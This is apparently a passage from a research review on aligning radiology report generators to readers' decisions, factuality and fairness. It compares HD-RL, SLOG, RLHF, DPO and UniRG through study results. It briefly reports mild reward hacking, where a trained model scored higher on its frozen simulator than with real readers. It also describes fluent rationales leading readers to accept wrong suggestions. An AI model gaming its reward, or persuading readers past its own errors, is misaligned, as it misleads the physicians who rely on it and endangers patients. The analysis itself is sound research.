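Here $x$ is the post, $y$ is its true source and $e$ is the explanation, the list of hints that the model $\pi_\theta$ writes. $P_H(a \mid x,e)$ is the share of readers who would give answer $a$, and the utility $U$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. As with SLOG's ratings, a different $U$ could penalise some mistakes more than others.

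Nobody knows $P_H$, so a decision simulator, $S_\phi$, stands in for it, much as the quality surrogate does in SLOG. The simulator averages five small neural networks. Their input is the numerical vector that a frozen copy of Qwen 3.6, an open language model, produces when it processes the post and the hints. The reward for an explanation is

$$r = \log S_\phi(a = y \mid x, e)$$

the logarithm of the predicted chance of a correct decision. Raising that chance from 20% to 30% adds 0.41 to the reward, whereas raising it from 80% to 90% adds only 0.12, so training concentrates on the most misleading explanations. Shu and colleagues then trained another copy of Qwen 3.6 with GRPO, using eight explanations per post, a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a small charge for every token.

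In the final trial, 1,277 participants, each randomly assigned to one of seven conditions, made 14,789 decisions about 678 posts that were not used in training. The table gives the share of correct decisions, adjusted for differences between participants and between posts.

| Explanation | All posts | Human-written | AI-written | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% | 81 |
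| Untrained Qwen 3.6 | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% | 60 |
| Untrained, with examples of good and bad hints | 53.1% | 63.3% | 42.6% | 38 |
| RLHF | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% | 97 |
| Trained on the model's own accuracy | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% | 326 |
| Trained on simulated readers' decisions | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% | 350 |
| HD-RL | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% | 325 |

The 95% interval is 62.2% to 65.3% for HD-RL and 53.5% to 56.8% for the best alternative. The conditions did not all run at the same time, so the groups may have differed in ways that randomisation would normally prevent. Such differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than eight points.

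### Preferred text and correct decisions

For the RLHF condition, 1,819 people made 18,891 choices between pairs of explanations. Shu and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on these choices and then used it to tune Qwen 3.6. In a separate check, people preferred the RLHF explanations to those of the commercial models in 62.2% of 550 comparisons. Yet readers of the RLHF explanations were correct in only 54.0% of their decisions, and on AI-written posts they did no better than people who saw no explanation.

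The preference data help explain this. When an AI had written the post, and one explanation pointed towards AI and the other towards a human, people chose the correct one 50.8% of the time, which is close to chance. But the explanation greatly affected decisions. In the data that trained the simulator, readers of AI-written posts were right 65.3% of the time when the hints pointed towards AI and 37.3% when they pointed towards a human. People somewhat preferred longer explanations, choosing the longer one 58.7% of the time when it was more than 50 words longer.

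These readers couldn't tell who had written the posts, so they could hardly have preferred the more accurate hints. A radiologist who compares two drafts with the X-ray can see that one has missed the pneumothorax, and will usually reject it. Expert preferences should therefore track the quality of decisions better than these readers' preferences did. HD-RL also had the correct answers during training, and RLHF did not. But those answers alone can't explain HD-RL's lead, because two other trained models also had them and reached only 54.7% and 55.2%.

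Earlier experiments suggest that preferences are least informative when the AI is wrong. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), lay people judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a given level. A simulated AI recommended an answer, which was right three times out of four, and explained it by either listing the ingredients it had recognised or showing four similar plates. Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the list.

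| | List of ingredients | Similar plates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

The AI gave three right answers for every wrong one, so these figures average 73% and 74%, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in overall performance. The preferred explanation was worse only at helping people catch the AI's mistakes. That is a serious weakness in a report generator, because physicians read the draft to catch mistakes.

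Preferences also changed with the task. In a second experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer instead of judging the food themselves, and 62% preferred the similar plates. Ranking drafts for a developer is likewise a different task from treating a patient, so physicians' rankings might not match what they would want when treating patients.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that make people think before they see an AI's advice. Participants had to wait 30 seconds, click a button or commit to their own answer first. The task was to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 27% of the time with these designs and 8% of the time when the advice appeared immediately. With no AI, they found it 49% of the time. People who liked or trusted the AI more tended to do worse on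 the questions it got wrong.

In the 2021 experiment, the average preference was 3.62 out of 5 for the designs that forced people to think and 3.78 for immediate advice, not a significant difference. The two kinds of design also led to almost identical performance across all questions, including those the AI got right. Shu and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite the experiment as evidence that the most helpful design got the least favourable ratings.

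All of these readers were lay people. Among clinicians, preferences depend on the reader's role. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared three impressions for each of 200 CT reports on cancer patients: the radiologist's original, one from a custom model fine-tuned on the same radiologists' past reports, and one from GPT-4.1. Ten clinicians judged the impressions without knowing their source. Rad AI, one of the two institutions behind the paper, makes the custom model, so the authors have a commercial interest in its performance.

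The published differences imply the following shares of first choices:

| Who chose | Original | Custom model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 radiologists who wrote the originals | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| 3 other radiologists | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| 3 oncologists | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |

GPT-4.1's impressions averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for the originals and 34 for the custom model, and both groups of radiologists marked them down heavily for length. The oncologists, who have to act on the impressions, rated them slightly clearer than the others and about equally useful. Tuning a model on the radiologists' choices would train it to write shorter impressions, even though the oncologists didn't seem to need them.

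Even raters in the same profession showed little agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the independent radiologists scored 0.03 on which impression was best, and the oncologists scored −0.09 on clinical usefulness. With so few raters, one person's taste could shift the results considerably. Phadke and colleagues also didn't measure any decisions, so nobody knows which impression would have led to the best treatment.

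Clinicians may prefer a report that contains serious errors. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a chest X-ray study that compared AI reports with clinicians' reports. In 77.7% of cases from one dataset, at least half of the raters judged the AI's report equal to or better than the clinician's. Both the AI's and the clinicians' reports contained clinically significant errors.

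### Predicting decisions from a sample

To test the simulator, Shu and colleagues gave it new posts, each with two explanations, and checked whether it could predict which explanation had led to more correct decisions. It was right for 64.1% of pairs, or 72.4% when the two explanations' shares of correct decisions differed by at least 25 percentage points.

The observed results were very noisy, which helps explain why those figures look weak. Suppose one explanation would lead 65% of all readers to the right answer and the other 37%, and four people read each. By chance, the worse explanation will sometimes match or beat the better one. Even a simulator that always picked the better explanation would score only about 78%, counting ties as half.

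The explanations also contributed most of the simulator's predictive power. Its log loss, the average of $-\ln p$ for the answers people gave, was 0.57 with the explanations and 0.67 without them. Always predicting a 50% chance would score 0.69. For this task, at least, data from a few thousand people was enough to predict how a text will influence its readers, though not very precisely.

The sample was "limited" for a public website but would be expensive to collect from physicians. At five minutes each, 21,263 decisions about X-rays would take them about 1,770 hours and cost about $354,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. Physicians who decided on 14 conditions after each report could make as many decisions in about 127 hours, but those decisions would cover only about 1,500 drafts, so the simulator would have far fewer examples of text to learn from.

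Simulated readers are much cheaper than human participants. To test them, Shu and colleagues prompted Qwen 3.6 to act as a participant and collected 21,263 decisions from it. They kept the rest of the training the same.

| | Real readers | Simulated reader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions before training | 51.3% | 76.4% |
| Correct on human-written posts | 61.2% | 86.5% |
| Correct on AI-written posts | 41.2% | 66.4% |
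| Simulator's log loss (lower is better) | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Real readers' accuracy after training | 63.8% | 55.2% |

Although the simulated reader's decisions were far easier to predict, training on them was far less useful. Shu and colleagues suggest that the language model acting as the reader could already recognise AI-written text. If so, it didn't need the hints, and its decisions could show little about which hints would help people who need them.

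This result is a warning for research that uses clinician proxies, and it applies most directly to ConfGuide, whose simulated physicians are also prompted language models. SLOG's clinician proxy may not know more than a physician does, but it learned only from radiologists' reports. It therefore had no chance to learn how physicians respond to machine-written drafts, such as that a tired reader skims long reports or trusts a confident sentence too much.

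The gap may be narrower in medicine, because a physician shares much more of a medical model's knowledge than these volunteers shared of Qwen's. Developers could test this before training anything by having a physician make 300 real decisions, which would take about 25 hours, and then checking whether the proxy makes the same mistakes on the same drafts.

### From the simulator's score to real readers

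The simulator predicted that 71.2% of decisions would be correct with the HD-RL explanations, but the unadjusted figure for real readers was 63.7%. Readers therefore gained about 12 points over the original 51.3%, compared with the predicted gain of about 20.

| Training | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HD-RL | 71.2% | 63.7% |
| Simulated readers' decisions | 55.1% | 55.1% |
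| RLHF | 51.4% | 54.3% |
| The model's own accuracy | 48.4% | 54.7% |

The simulator overestimated accuracy only for the model that had trained against it, as one would expect from mild reward hacking. Most of the gain was real, but the simulator stayed frozen during training, so longer training could have widened the gap between predicted and actual accuracy. SLOG may have had the same problem, since it raised predicted quality but lowered the pulmonologist's accuracy.

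Shu and colleagues repeated the experiment with short speeches from the US Congress, asking readers whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. They trained a new simulator on 11,615 decisions. In the trial, 480 people made 4,787 decisions. They were correct 61.7% of the time with HD-RL, 51.2% with prompted explanations and 50.7% with no explanation. The method improved accuracy in both experiments, but both tested lay readers who had two options and were close to guessing without help.

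A radiologist reading an X-ray starts from a much higher level, so there is less room for improvement and more for harm. In the main experiment, the model trained on its own accuracy identified the source of 85.6% of posts by itself, over 20 percentage points more than people did with HD-RL's help. Readers would probably have done better if they had simply seen the model's answer. Hints make more sense when the reader has information that the model lacks, as a physician who has examined the patient usually does.

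### Automation bias when a human makes every decision

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Banerjee and colleagues wrote in their 2023 outline of learning to guide that the approach avoids this problem "entirely" because the human makes every decision. The human is then responsible for the decision, but the text can still influence it.

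HD-RL's hints never state an answer, and a human made every decision, but accuracy on AI-written posts still differed by 28 points depending on which way the original hints pointed. HD-RL's explanations pointed towards AI for 81.4% of AI-written posts, compared with under 40% for every other method. It therefore improved decisions largely by steering readers in the right direction more often, and readers who follow its hints can be expected to follow some that are wrong.

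Wrong suggestions can also mislead radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI marks cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but had no effect on very experienced readers.

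Omissions may be particularly dangerous. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test on 60 mammograms, 14 of which had false-negative AI results. On those 14, the radiologists' median sensitivity was 39% with the AI and 71% without it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking also showed slightly fewer and shorter fixations on the images when readers had the AI. A draft that reads "No pneumothorax" could have the same effect by giving the radiologist less reason to search the top of the lung.

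These experiments used marks and categories, but report generators write prose, which can also persuade. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from a language model, each with a written rationale. A higher-quality rationale lowered readers' odds of rejecting a correct suggestion by 21%, but raised their odds of accepting a wrong one by 71%. In one case, the model suggested the wrong tumour with a rationale that scored 4 out of 5, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. Greater expertise nearly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

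Raters tend to reward clear and convincing writing in preference tuning. If tuning improves the writing more than the diagnoses, the remaining errors become harder to catch. Training on readers' decisions should help in principle, since a persuasive error leads to a wrong decision and a low score. But the penalty works only if the readers who supply the training data, or the proxies that replace them, are persuaded by the same errors as the eventual readers.

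### Radiologists who edit AI drafts

Studies of full drafts are more reassuring, though they give little direct evidence about errors. Morton's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* reports that radiologists' documentation efficiency improved by 15.5%, with no loss of clinical accuracy, when they used a draft-writing model in live practice. In the EyeFM trial, ophthalmologists with the AI made more correct diagnoses than those without it. Overall results like these can still hide harm from the minority of drafts that are wrong, if good drafts help often enough to outweigh it.

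Radiologists may check drafts less carefully as they get used to them. In an experiment with 756 chest X-rays, five radiologists approved 54.6% of AI drafts unedited at first and 60.2% by the end, while their reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The researchers say these changes did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports. The figures could mean that the radiologists learned which drafts they could trust, or that they became less vigilant.

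The most direct test is to plant errors in draft reports and see whether radiologists remove them. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with 20 chest CT scans and three readers, two of whom were still in training. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original reports and added one to three errors to half of the drafts. Each reader started from a draft for some scans and from a standard template for a normal scan for the others.

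Drafts cut the median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds. An independent radiologist then found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with drafts (about 8 in 30 reports) and 0.38 with templates (about 11 in 29). A simple calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval from 72% fewer errors with drafts to 75% more, so the experiment can't rule out substantial anchoring. Acosta and colleagues also found no significant difference for the drafts with planted errors, but they don't give separate figures for those drafts. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which one of them co-founded.

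The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, correct or not. The highlighting directs readers to invented findings, which they can then check and delete, but it doesn't help them notice findings the draft leaves out. The template has the same weakness, since it describes a normal scan until the reader changes it.

A larger version of this experiment could compare drafts from a preference-tuned model with drafts from a decision-tuned one. Suppose 20% of planted errors remain in the signed report with one kind of draft and 30% with the other. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 290 drafts of each kind, with one error per draft, before allowing for differences between readers. At 435 seconds a report, those 580 or so drafts would take about 70 hours of a radiologist's time.

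## How decision alignment differs from factuality and fairness alignment

Banerjee and colleagues, who developed SLOG, distinguish it from RLHF by saying that it improves text for a specific human decision "rather than for factuality and fairness in general". They cite the InstructGPT paper for those general aims. Elsewhere in their paper, they describe RLHF's aims as better factuality and less harmful content, and don't mention fairness. This second description is closer to the aims of InstructGPT, which was meant to be helpful, honest and harmless.

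### Truth, toxicity and bias in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on labellers' overall preferences. A true answer therefore scored better than a false one only if labellers noticed the difference and gave it enough weight. InstructGPT was still generally more truthful than GPT-3. In tasks where every fact should come from the input, such as summarising a document, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Report writing is similar, because the facts should come from the X-ray. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The smallest InstructGPT model, however, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

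The effect on toxic language depended on the prompt, because InstructGPT had mostly become better at following instructions. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the models were told to be respectful, and about as many without that instruction. When the models were told to use toxic language, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's.

Ouyang and colleagues measured bias by calculating how evenly a model divided its probability between two paired sentences. An even division has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 division has 0.47 bits. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 by this measure, and it became more biased when prompted to be respectful.

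RLHF therefore improved factuality in this case but not fairness. Tests of this kind would also be of little use for evaluating a report generator. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) point out in *FairLLaVA* that radiology reports seldom contain words such as "he" or "she", so there is little stereotyped wording to find. A report generator is more likely to be unfair by missing more disease in one group of patients than in another.

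### Statements, decisions and differences between groups

Factuality alignment scores statements. Xie, Schenck and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful AI in Medicine*, a systematic review, divide factual errors into those that contradict the source and those that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If a radiology report denies any fluid around the left lung, a summary that describes the fluid there as growing makes an error of the first kind. If the report doesn't mention fluid on the right, a summary that describes a large amount there makes an error of the second. For a report $r$ with statements $s_1, \dots, s_n$, a simple factuality score is the share that the source supports:

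$$F(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[s_j \text{ is supported}]$$

Decision alignment, as in HD-RL, scores a report by the expected quality of the decision its reader makes, written $D_k(r)$ for decision $k$ and report $r$.

Fairness alignment concerns differences between groups, so it needs one of the other scores to start from. If $M_g$ is the average score for patients in group $g$, the usual measure is the gap between the best-served group and the worst-served one:

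$$\Delta = \max_g M_g - \min_g M_g$$

| Target | What developers need | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | A way to check each statement | A true report that leaves out the finding that matters |
| Decision quality | A known decision, its correct answer, and readers or a proxy | A false statement that doesn't affect this decision |
| Fairness | Each patient's group, and a score to compare | A model that is equally bad for everyone |

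Two reports could describe the first X-ray of a patient with a small pneumothorax. Report A reads "No effusion. Heart of normal size." Report B reads "Small right apical pneumothorax. No effusion. Heart of normal size, but larger than on the previous X-ray." Everything in report A is true, but it omits the pneumothorax. Report B includes the pneumothorax but refers to an earlier X-ray that never took place.

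| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported statements | 2 of 2 (100%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Emergency physician: treat or observe for pneumothorax? | Wrong | Right |
| Family doctor: order an ultrasound of the heart? | Right | Wrong |
| Surgeon: drain fluid from around the lung? | Right | Right |

Report A is more factual, but report B is better for deciding whether to treat. For deciding whether to investigate the heart, report A is better because report B's invented comparison suggests a problem that isn't there. The two are equally good for deciding whether to drain fluid. Unfairness would appear only across many patients, for instance if the model omitted more pneumothoraces in women than in men.

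The choice of factuality score matters too. GREEN also counts missing findings as errors, so it would give report A $2/(2+1) = 0.67$ and report B $3/(3+1) = 0.75$, even if the invented comparison counts as a significant error. A factuality score that penalises omissions is closer to a decision score, but it still doesn't depend on who reads the report.

### DPO against invented earlier examinations

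Invented comparisons like the one in report B were the target of an early attempt at factuality alignment. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, describe it as the first use of DPO on a medical vision-language model. (They are a different group from the developers of SLOG.)

Researchers took 20,000 reports from MIMIC-CXR that contained the letters "compar", as in "compared with". GPT-4 kept lines that made no reference to an earlier examination, rewrote lines that partly depended on one, and deleted lines that were meaningless without it. For example, "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". In each pair, the rewritten report was preferred and the radiologist's original was rejected. Filtering left 19,806 pairs. No clinician ranked any reports, although radiologists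 helped compile the list of terms and examples that guided GPT-4.

To avoid penalising the correct statements in a rejected report, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues multiplied the log-probabilities of the unaffected lines by a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(\pi, y, x) = \sum_{i\ \text{affected}} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{i\ \text{unaffected}} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

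This weighted sum replaces the ordinary log-probability in the DPO loss. If the affected lines of a report have a log-probability of −12 and the others −8, the sum is −20 with $\gamma = 1$, −16 with $\gamma = 0.5$ and −12 with $\gamma = 0$. The loss is standard DPO when $\gamma = 1$ and depends only on the references to earlier examinations when $\gamma = 0$.

The table gives results on 1,383 test studies, except for the last column, which comes from blinded readings of 33 studies by a radiologist or a radiology resident. A major error is one likely to affect patient management.

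| Training | Lines per report citing an earlier exam | RadCliQ (lower is better) | RadGraph F1 | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 1.39 | 0.201 | 64% |
| SFT on rewritten reports | 1.28 | 1.01 | 0.260 | 61% |
| DPO, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.42 | 1.34 | 0.194 | 64% |
| DPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.28 | 1.42 | 0.175 | 85% |
| DPO, $\gamma = 0$ | 0.39 | 1.36 | 0.197 | 70% |

DPO cut references to earlier examinations by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. Software counted these references by searching for 43 terms, including "lower", which also appears in "right lower lobe". The expert readers found a smaller reduction, by a factor of 1.9 to 3.2.

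With $\gamma$ at 0 or 1, the accuracy metrics barely changed. The model with $\gamma = 0.5$ had the largest reduction, but its RadGraph F1 was significantly lower, and it made major errors in 28 of the 33 reports, compared with 21 before tuning. A difference of seven reports is only weak evidence of harm. Still, the 4.8-fold figure and the claim of unchanged accuracy apply to different models.

Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the DPO loss was necessary, since SFT on the same rewritten reports hardly reduced the number of examinations the model invented. But GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references to earlier examinations. By the paper's counts, the rewritten training reports still had about 1.17 lines with such references each, and the model trained on them wrote 1.28 per report. SFT may have reproduced the references left in its training data, so cleaner data might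 have worked without DPO.

Factuality also improved without a matching improvement in decision quality. With standard DPO, the model invented far fewer examinations, but the share of reports with an error likely to affect patient care stayed at 64%. Some of the rewriting could still help a physician, who can't tell from "Cardiac size is unchanged" whether the heart is enlarged. A model that learns to describe the heart's size instead gives the reader more to act on.

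### Fewer clinical errors with UniRG

A broader factuality method from 2026 is UniRG, which Liu and colleagues at Microsoft Research used to train a chest X-ray model on more than 560,000 studies. After SFT, training continued with reinforcement learning in two steps. The first used a weighted mix of BERTScore, agreement on CheXbert's 14 labels and RadGraph F1, with the weights that RadCliQ gives them. The second added a reward from CheXprompt, which has a language model count the clinical errors in a draft. For $n$ errors, this reward is

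$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Going from one error to none raises the reward by 0.5, but going from four errors to three raises it by only 0.05. The model therefore gains most from correcting reports that are already nearly right. Like GREEN, the formula weights all counted errors equally.

Without the CheXprompt reward, the number of errors fluctuated during training rather than falling steadily. With it, 21.3% of the final model's reports had no errors and 14.8% had four or more, compared with 3.1% and 43.5% for MedGemma. CheXprompt supplied both the reward and these counts, so the evaluation by four board-certified radiologists from three countries is a fairer test. They compared the drafts with the current and earlier X-rays and counted clinically significant errors.

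| Model | False findings per report | Omissions per report |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| MedVersa | 0.43 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| UniRG-CXR | 0.29 | 0.88 |

UniRG's model made the fewest false findings and the fewest omissions, with 41% fewer false findings than GPT-5 but only 10% fewer omissions. About three quarters of the UniRG model's errors were omissions. A score that checks only the statements in a report would not count these omissions, so training on it would do nothing to reduce them.

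### Would more unlabelled X-rays make SLOG's reports truer?

In the SLOG paper, Banerjee and colleagues argue that their method "directly maximizes factuality" on the X-rays used for tuning. If so, tuning on more unlabelled X-rays could reduce false statements without further labelling, because only the surrogate needs labelled examples.

SLOG maximises the predicted chance of a correct decision while minimising the ordinary text loss, and its decision term contains no penalty for false statements. If the only decision is whether to treat the pneumothorax, report B gets full marks on that term despite its invented examination. Tuning on a million more X-rays wouldn't change that.

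More X-rays could reduce false statements that lead to wrong decisions, but only to the extent that the surrogate detects them. A larger sample makes the average predicted quality more representative of new patients. The random error in that average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 100 times as many X-rays reduce it to a tenth. The surrogate's mistakes remain because its parameters are frozen during tuning. If it wrongly scores text higher for mentioning a lung lesion, the generator will learn that bias more reliably from extra X-rays.

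Banerjee and colleagues did not test the claim, since they varied only the number of labelled reports. The closest evidence is discouraging, because the pulmonologist made more false-positive diagnoses with SLOG's reports than with those from ordinary fine-tuning. But the comparison doesn't settle the question, because it measured the pulmonologist's errors rather than false statements in the reports, and both models had access to the same images. A direct test would keep the surrogate fixed, fine-tune models on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 X-rays, and have radiologists count the false statements in each model's reports.

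### How an average hides a group

Suppose a report generator leads to the right decision for 90% of patients in a group of 900 and 60% of patients in a group of 100. Further training raises the rate to 92% in the larger group and lowers it to 50% in the smaller one.

| | Large group | Small group | All patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 810 of 900 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 87.0% | 30 points |
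| After | 828 of 900 (92%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 87.8% | 42 points |

Eighteen patients gain and ten lose, so the average rises by 0.8 points. SLOG averages predicted quality over all its tuning images, so its loss would also improve if the surrogate's predictions were accurate. The same would happen with an average factuality score. Developers would notice the harm only if they looked at the groups separately or gave each group equal weight. With equal weights, the average falls from 75% to 71%.

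*Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024) includes an example of an average score improving without helping the worst-served group. It compares three report generators with different image encoders, using ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap and accounts for word order. Replacing BiomedCLIP with RAD-DINO raised the average on MIMIC-CXR from 23.1 to 24.6, but the score for Asian patients, who had the lowest scores with every encoder, stayed at 16.6. The paper reports no sign of reduced fairness, though the gap between the average and the worst group grew from 6.5 points to 8.0. Some of that increase may be noise because the data include few Asian patients.

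Reporting only the gap has the opposite problem, because a model can close it by being bad for everyone. Bhosale and colleagues therefore use an "equity-scaled" score:

$$ES = \frac{M_{all}}{1 + \Delta}$$

where $M_{all}$ is the overall score. In the example with 1,000 patients, it falls from $87/31 = 2.8$ to $87.8/43 = 2.0$, as it should. But it can also penalise small gaps far too heavily. A model that is right for 90% of the large group and 85% of the small one scores about $89.5/6 = 15$, while a model that is right for only 20% of each group scores 20. The ranking even depends on the units. With fractions in place of percentages, the two models score 0.85 and 0.20, and the better one wins. Reporting the score for the worst-served group next to the average avoids these problems and is easier to understand.

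### Group differences in chest X-ray models

Bhosale and colleagues measured performance gaps by race, age and sex for several models on MIMIC-CXR. The table gives overall GREEN scores out of 100 and the gaps between the best-served and worst-served groups. LLaVA-Rad is a radiology model and Qwen2.5 is a general one.

| Model | GREEN, all patients | Gap by race | Gap by age | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
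| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| MedGemma-4B | 20.0 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 35.8 | 8.0 | 16.9 | 2.3 |

Qwen has the smallest gaps between groups but also the worst reports. LLaVA-Rad's score for its worst-served racial group must be at least $35.8 - 8.0 = 27.8$, while Qwen's score for its best-served racial group can't exceed $16.1 + 1.9 = 18.0$. Every racial group therefore gets better reports from LLaVA-Rad, even though its larger gaps make it look less fair.

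The gaps don't simply follow the amount of training data. White patients are by far the largest racial group in MIMIC-CXR, but none of the models did best on them, and scores were almost always highest for Black patients. Bhosale and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are imprecise. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups tends to look larger when some groups are small.

Which group gets worse text can depend on the measure. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested R2Gen, an older report generator, and a model that summarises radiology reports. The text scored better on ROUGE for women, younger patients and Black patients, but its agreement on the CheXpert labels was mostly better for women, older patients and white patients.

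The scores differ partly because the groups have different reports. Longer references tended to get lower ROUGE scores, and reports for patients with more positive labels tended to get higher CheXpert scores. Older patients' reports were slightly longer (62.9 words on average, compared with 60.2) and had slightly more labels. A gap in ROUGE may therefore reflect how much the radiologist wrote as well as how well the model read the image. These measures are even weaker evidence of whether a physician would make worse decisions for one group, and neither paper had clinicians make decisions from the reports.

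Models that classify X-rays avoid the problem of wording, but they also show large differences between patient groups. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) tested 48 findings on a Spanish dataset, PadChest. The rate of missed diagnoses differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 for 45 findings. Some findings had little more than 100 cases, so a few of the age gaps may be based on very few young patients.

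Fine-tuning can make such gaps worse. In *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025), fine-tuning increased unfairness in every model except GLoRIA. Afterward, the difference in F1 between men and women was 2.5 points for GLoRIA and 12.6 for a version of MedCLIP.

Liu and colleagues are more optimistic about UniRG, which they describe as fair because its scores for different groups overlapped and showed no noticeable drop. But they tested this on only 200 studies. If half were from men and half from women, and about 87% of reports were good, the test would have 80% power only if the sexes differed by at least about 13 percentage points. For a racial group with 20 patients, the difference would have to exceed 20 points. The model may well be fair, but a test of this size could easily miss a serious difference.

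### Attempts to reduce the differences

Chen and colleagues came closest to using preferences for fairness. For each case, they ranked several candidate texts by ROUGE and CheXpert scores. If $C_i$ is the candidate in position $i$ of the ranking, the loss penalises the model when it doesn't score $C_i$ above the next one by at least a margin $\delta_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rank} = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \max\big(0,\ \delta_i - \text{score}(C_i) + \text{score}(C_{i+1})\big)$$

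The penalty is 0.05 when the margin is 0.1 and two neighbouring candidates score 0.5 and 0.45. Chen and colleagues added this penalty to the ordinary text loss and updated the model only on the cases with the highest totals in each batch. The gaps between groups shrank by about 35% on average, while overall quality typically changed by less than 2%. Adding more male cases to balance the data had not removed the difference between the sexes.

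The method ranks texts using software, without clinicians. Its selection formula also leaves out race, sex and age, which is practical because many hospitals have incomplete demographic records, but the method doesn't directly optimise fairness. It chooses difficult cases, which helps a disadvantaged group only if that group's cases are more often difficult for the model.

FairLLaVA does use demographic labels, though not preferences. During fine-tuning, a small classifier learns to predict a patient's race, age group and sex from the report generator's internal representation of the X-ray. The generator's loss includes a penalty for how much that representation reveals:

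$$\text{penalty} = \text{mean}\big[\log \phi(a_i \mid h_i)\big] - \text{mean}\big[\log \phi(a_i \mid h_j)\big], \quad i \neq j$$

Here $\phi(a_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to patient $i$'s true group from that patient's representation $h_i$, and $h_j$ is another patient's representation. If the probability is 0.8 with $h_i$ and 0.5 with $h_j$, the penalty is $\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.5 = 0.47$. The penalty is zero if the representation contains no information about the group.

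Compared with LLaVA-Rad, FairLLaVA reduced the gaps in RadGraph F1 from 6.2 to 3.5 points by race, from 20.0 to 5.6 by age and from 2.2 to 0.5 by sex. The overall score fell slightly, from 29.8 to 28.5. Measured by GREEN, the gaps by age and sex also narrowed, but the gap by race widened from 8.0 to 10.0. Age and sex also affect which diseases are likely, which is a medical reason for caution. Bhosale and colleagues checked findings that were very common in a particular group and found that FairLLaVA mentioned them about as often as radiologists did, differing by at most 8 points.

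Preference tuning for fairness seems to be untried in report generators. Bhosale and colleagues knew of only one earlier method, by Chen and colleagues, designed to reduce gaps between demographic groups in these models. They also cite work on general language models that builds preference pairs by swapping demographic terms in prompts. That approach wouldn't transfer easily to X-rays, because the model can infer a patient's sex or race from the image, which swapping terms in the prompt doesn't change.

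A developer could instead use ordinary pairs of better and worse reports, calculate the DPO loss separately for each group, and give more weight to the group with the highest loss. The pairs would still need a reliable source, because if the old reports are less complete for one group, treating them as preferred would teach the model to keep writing less complete reports for that group.

### One report, many readers

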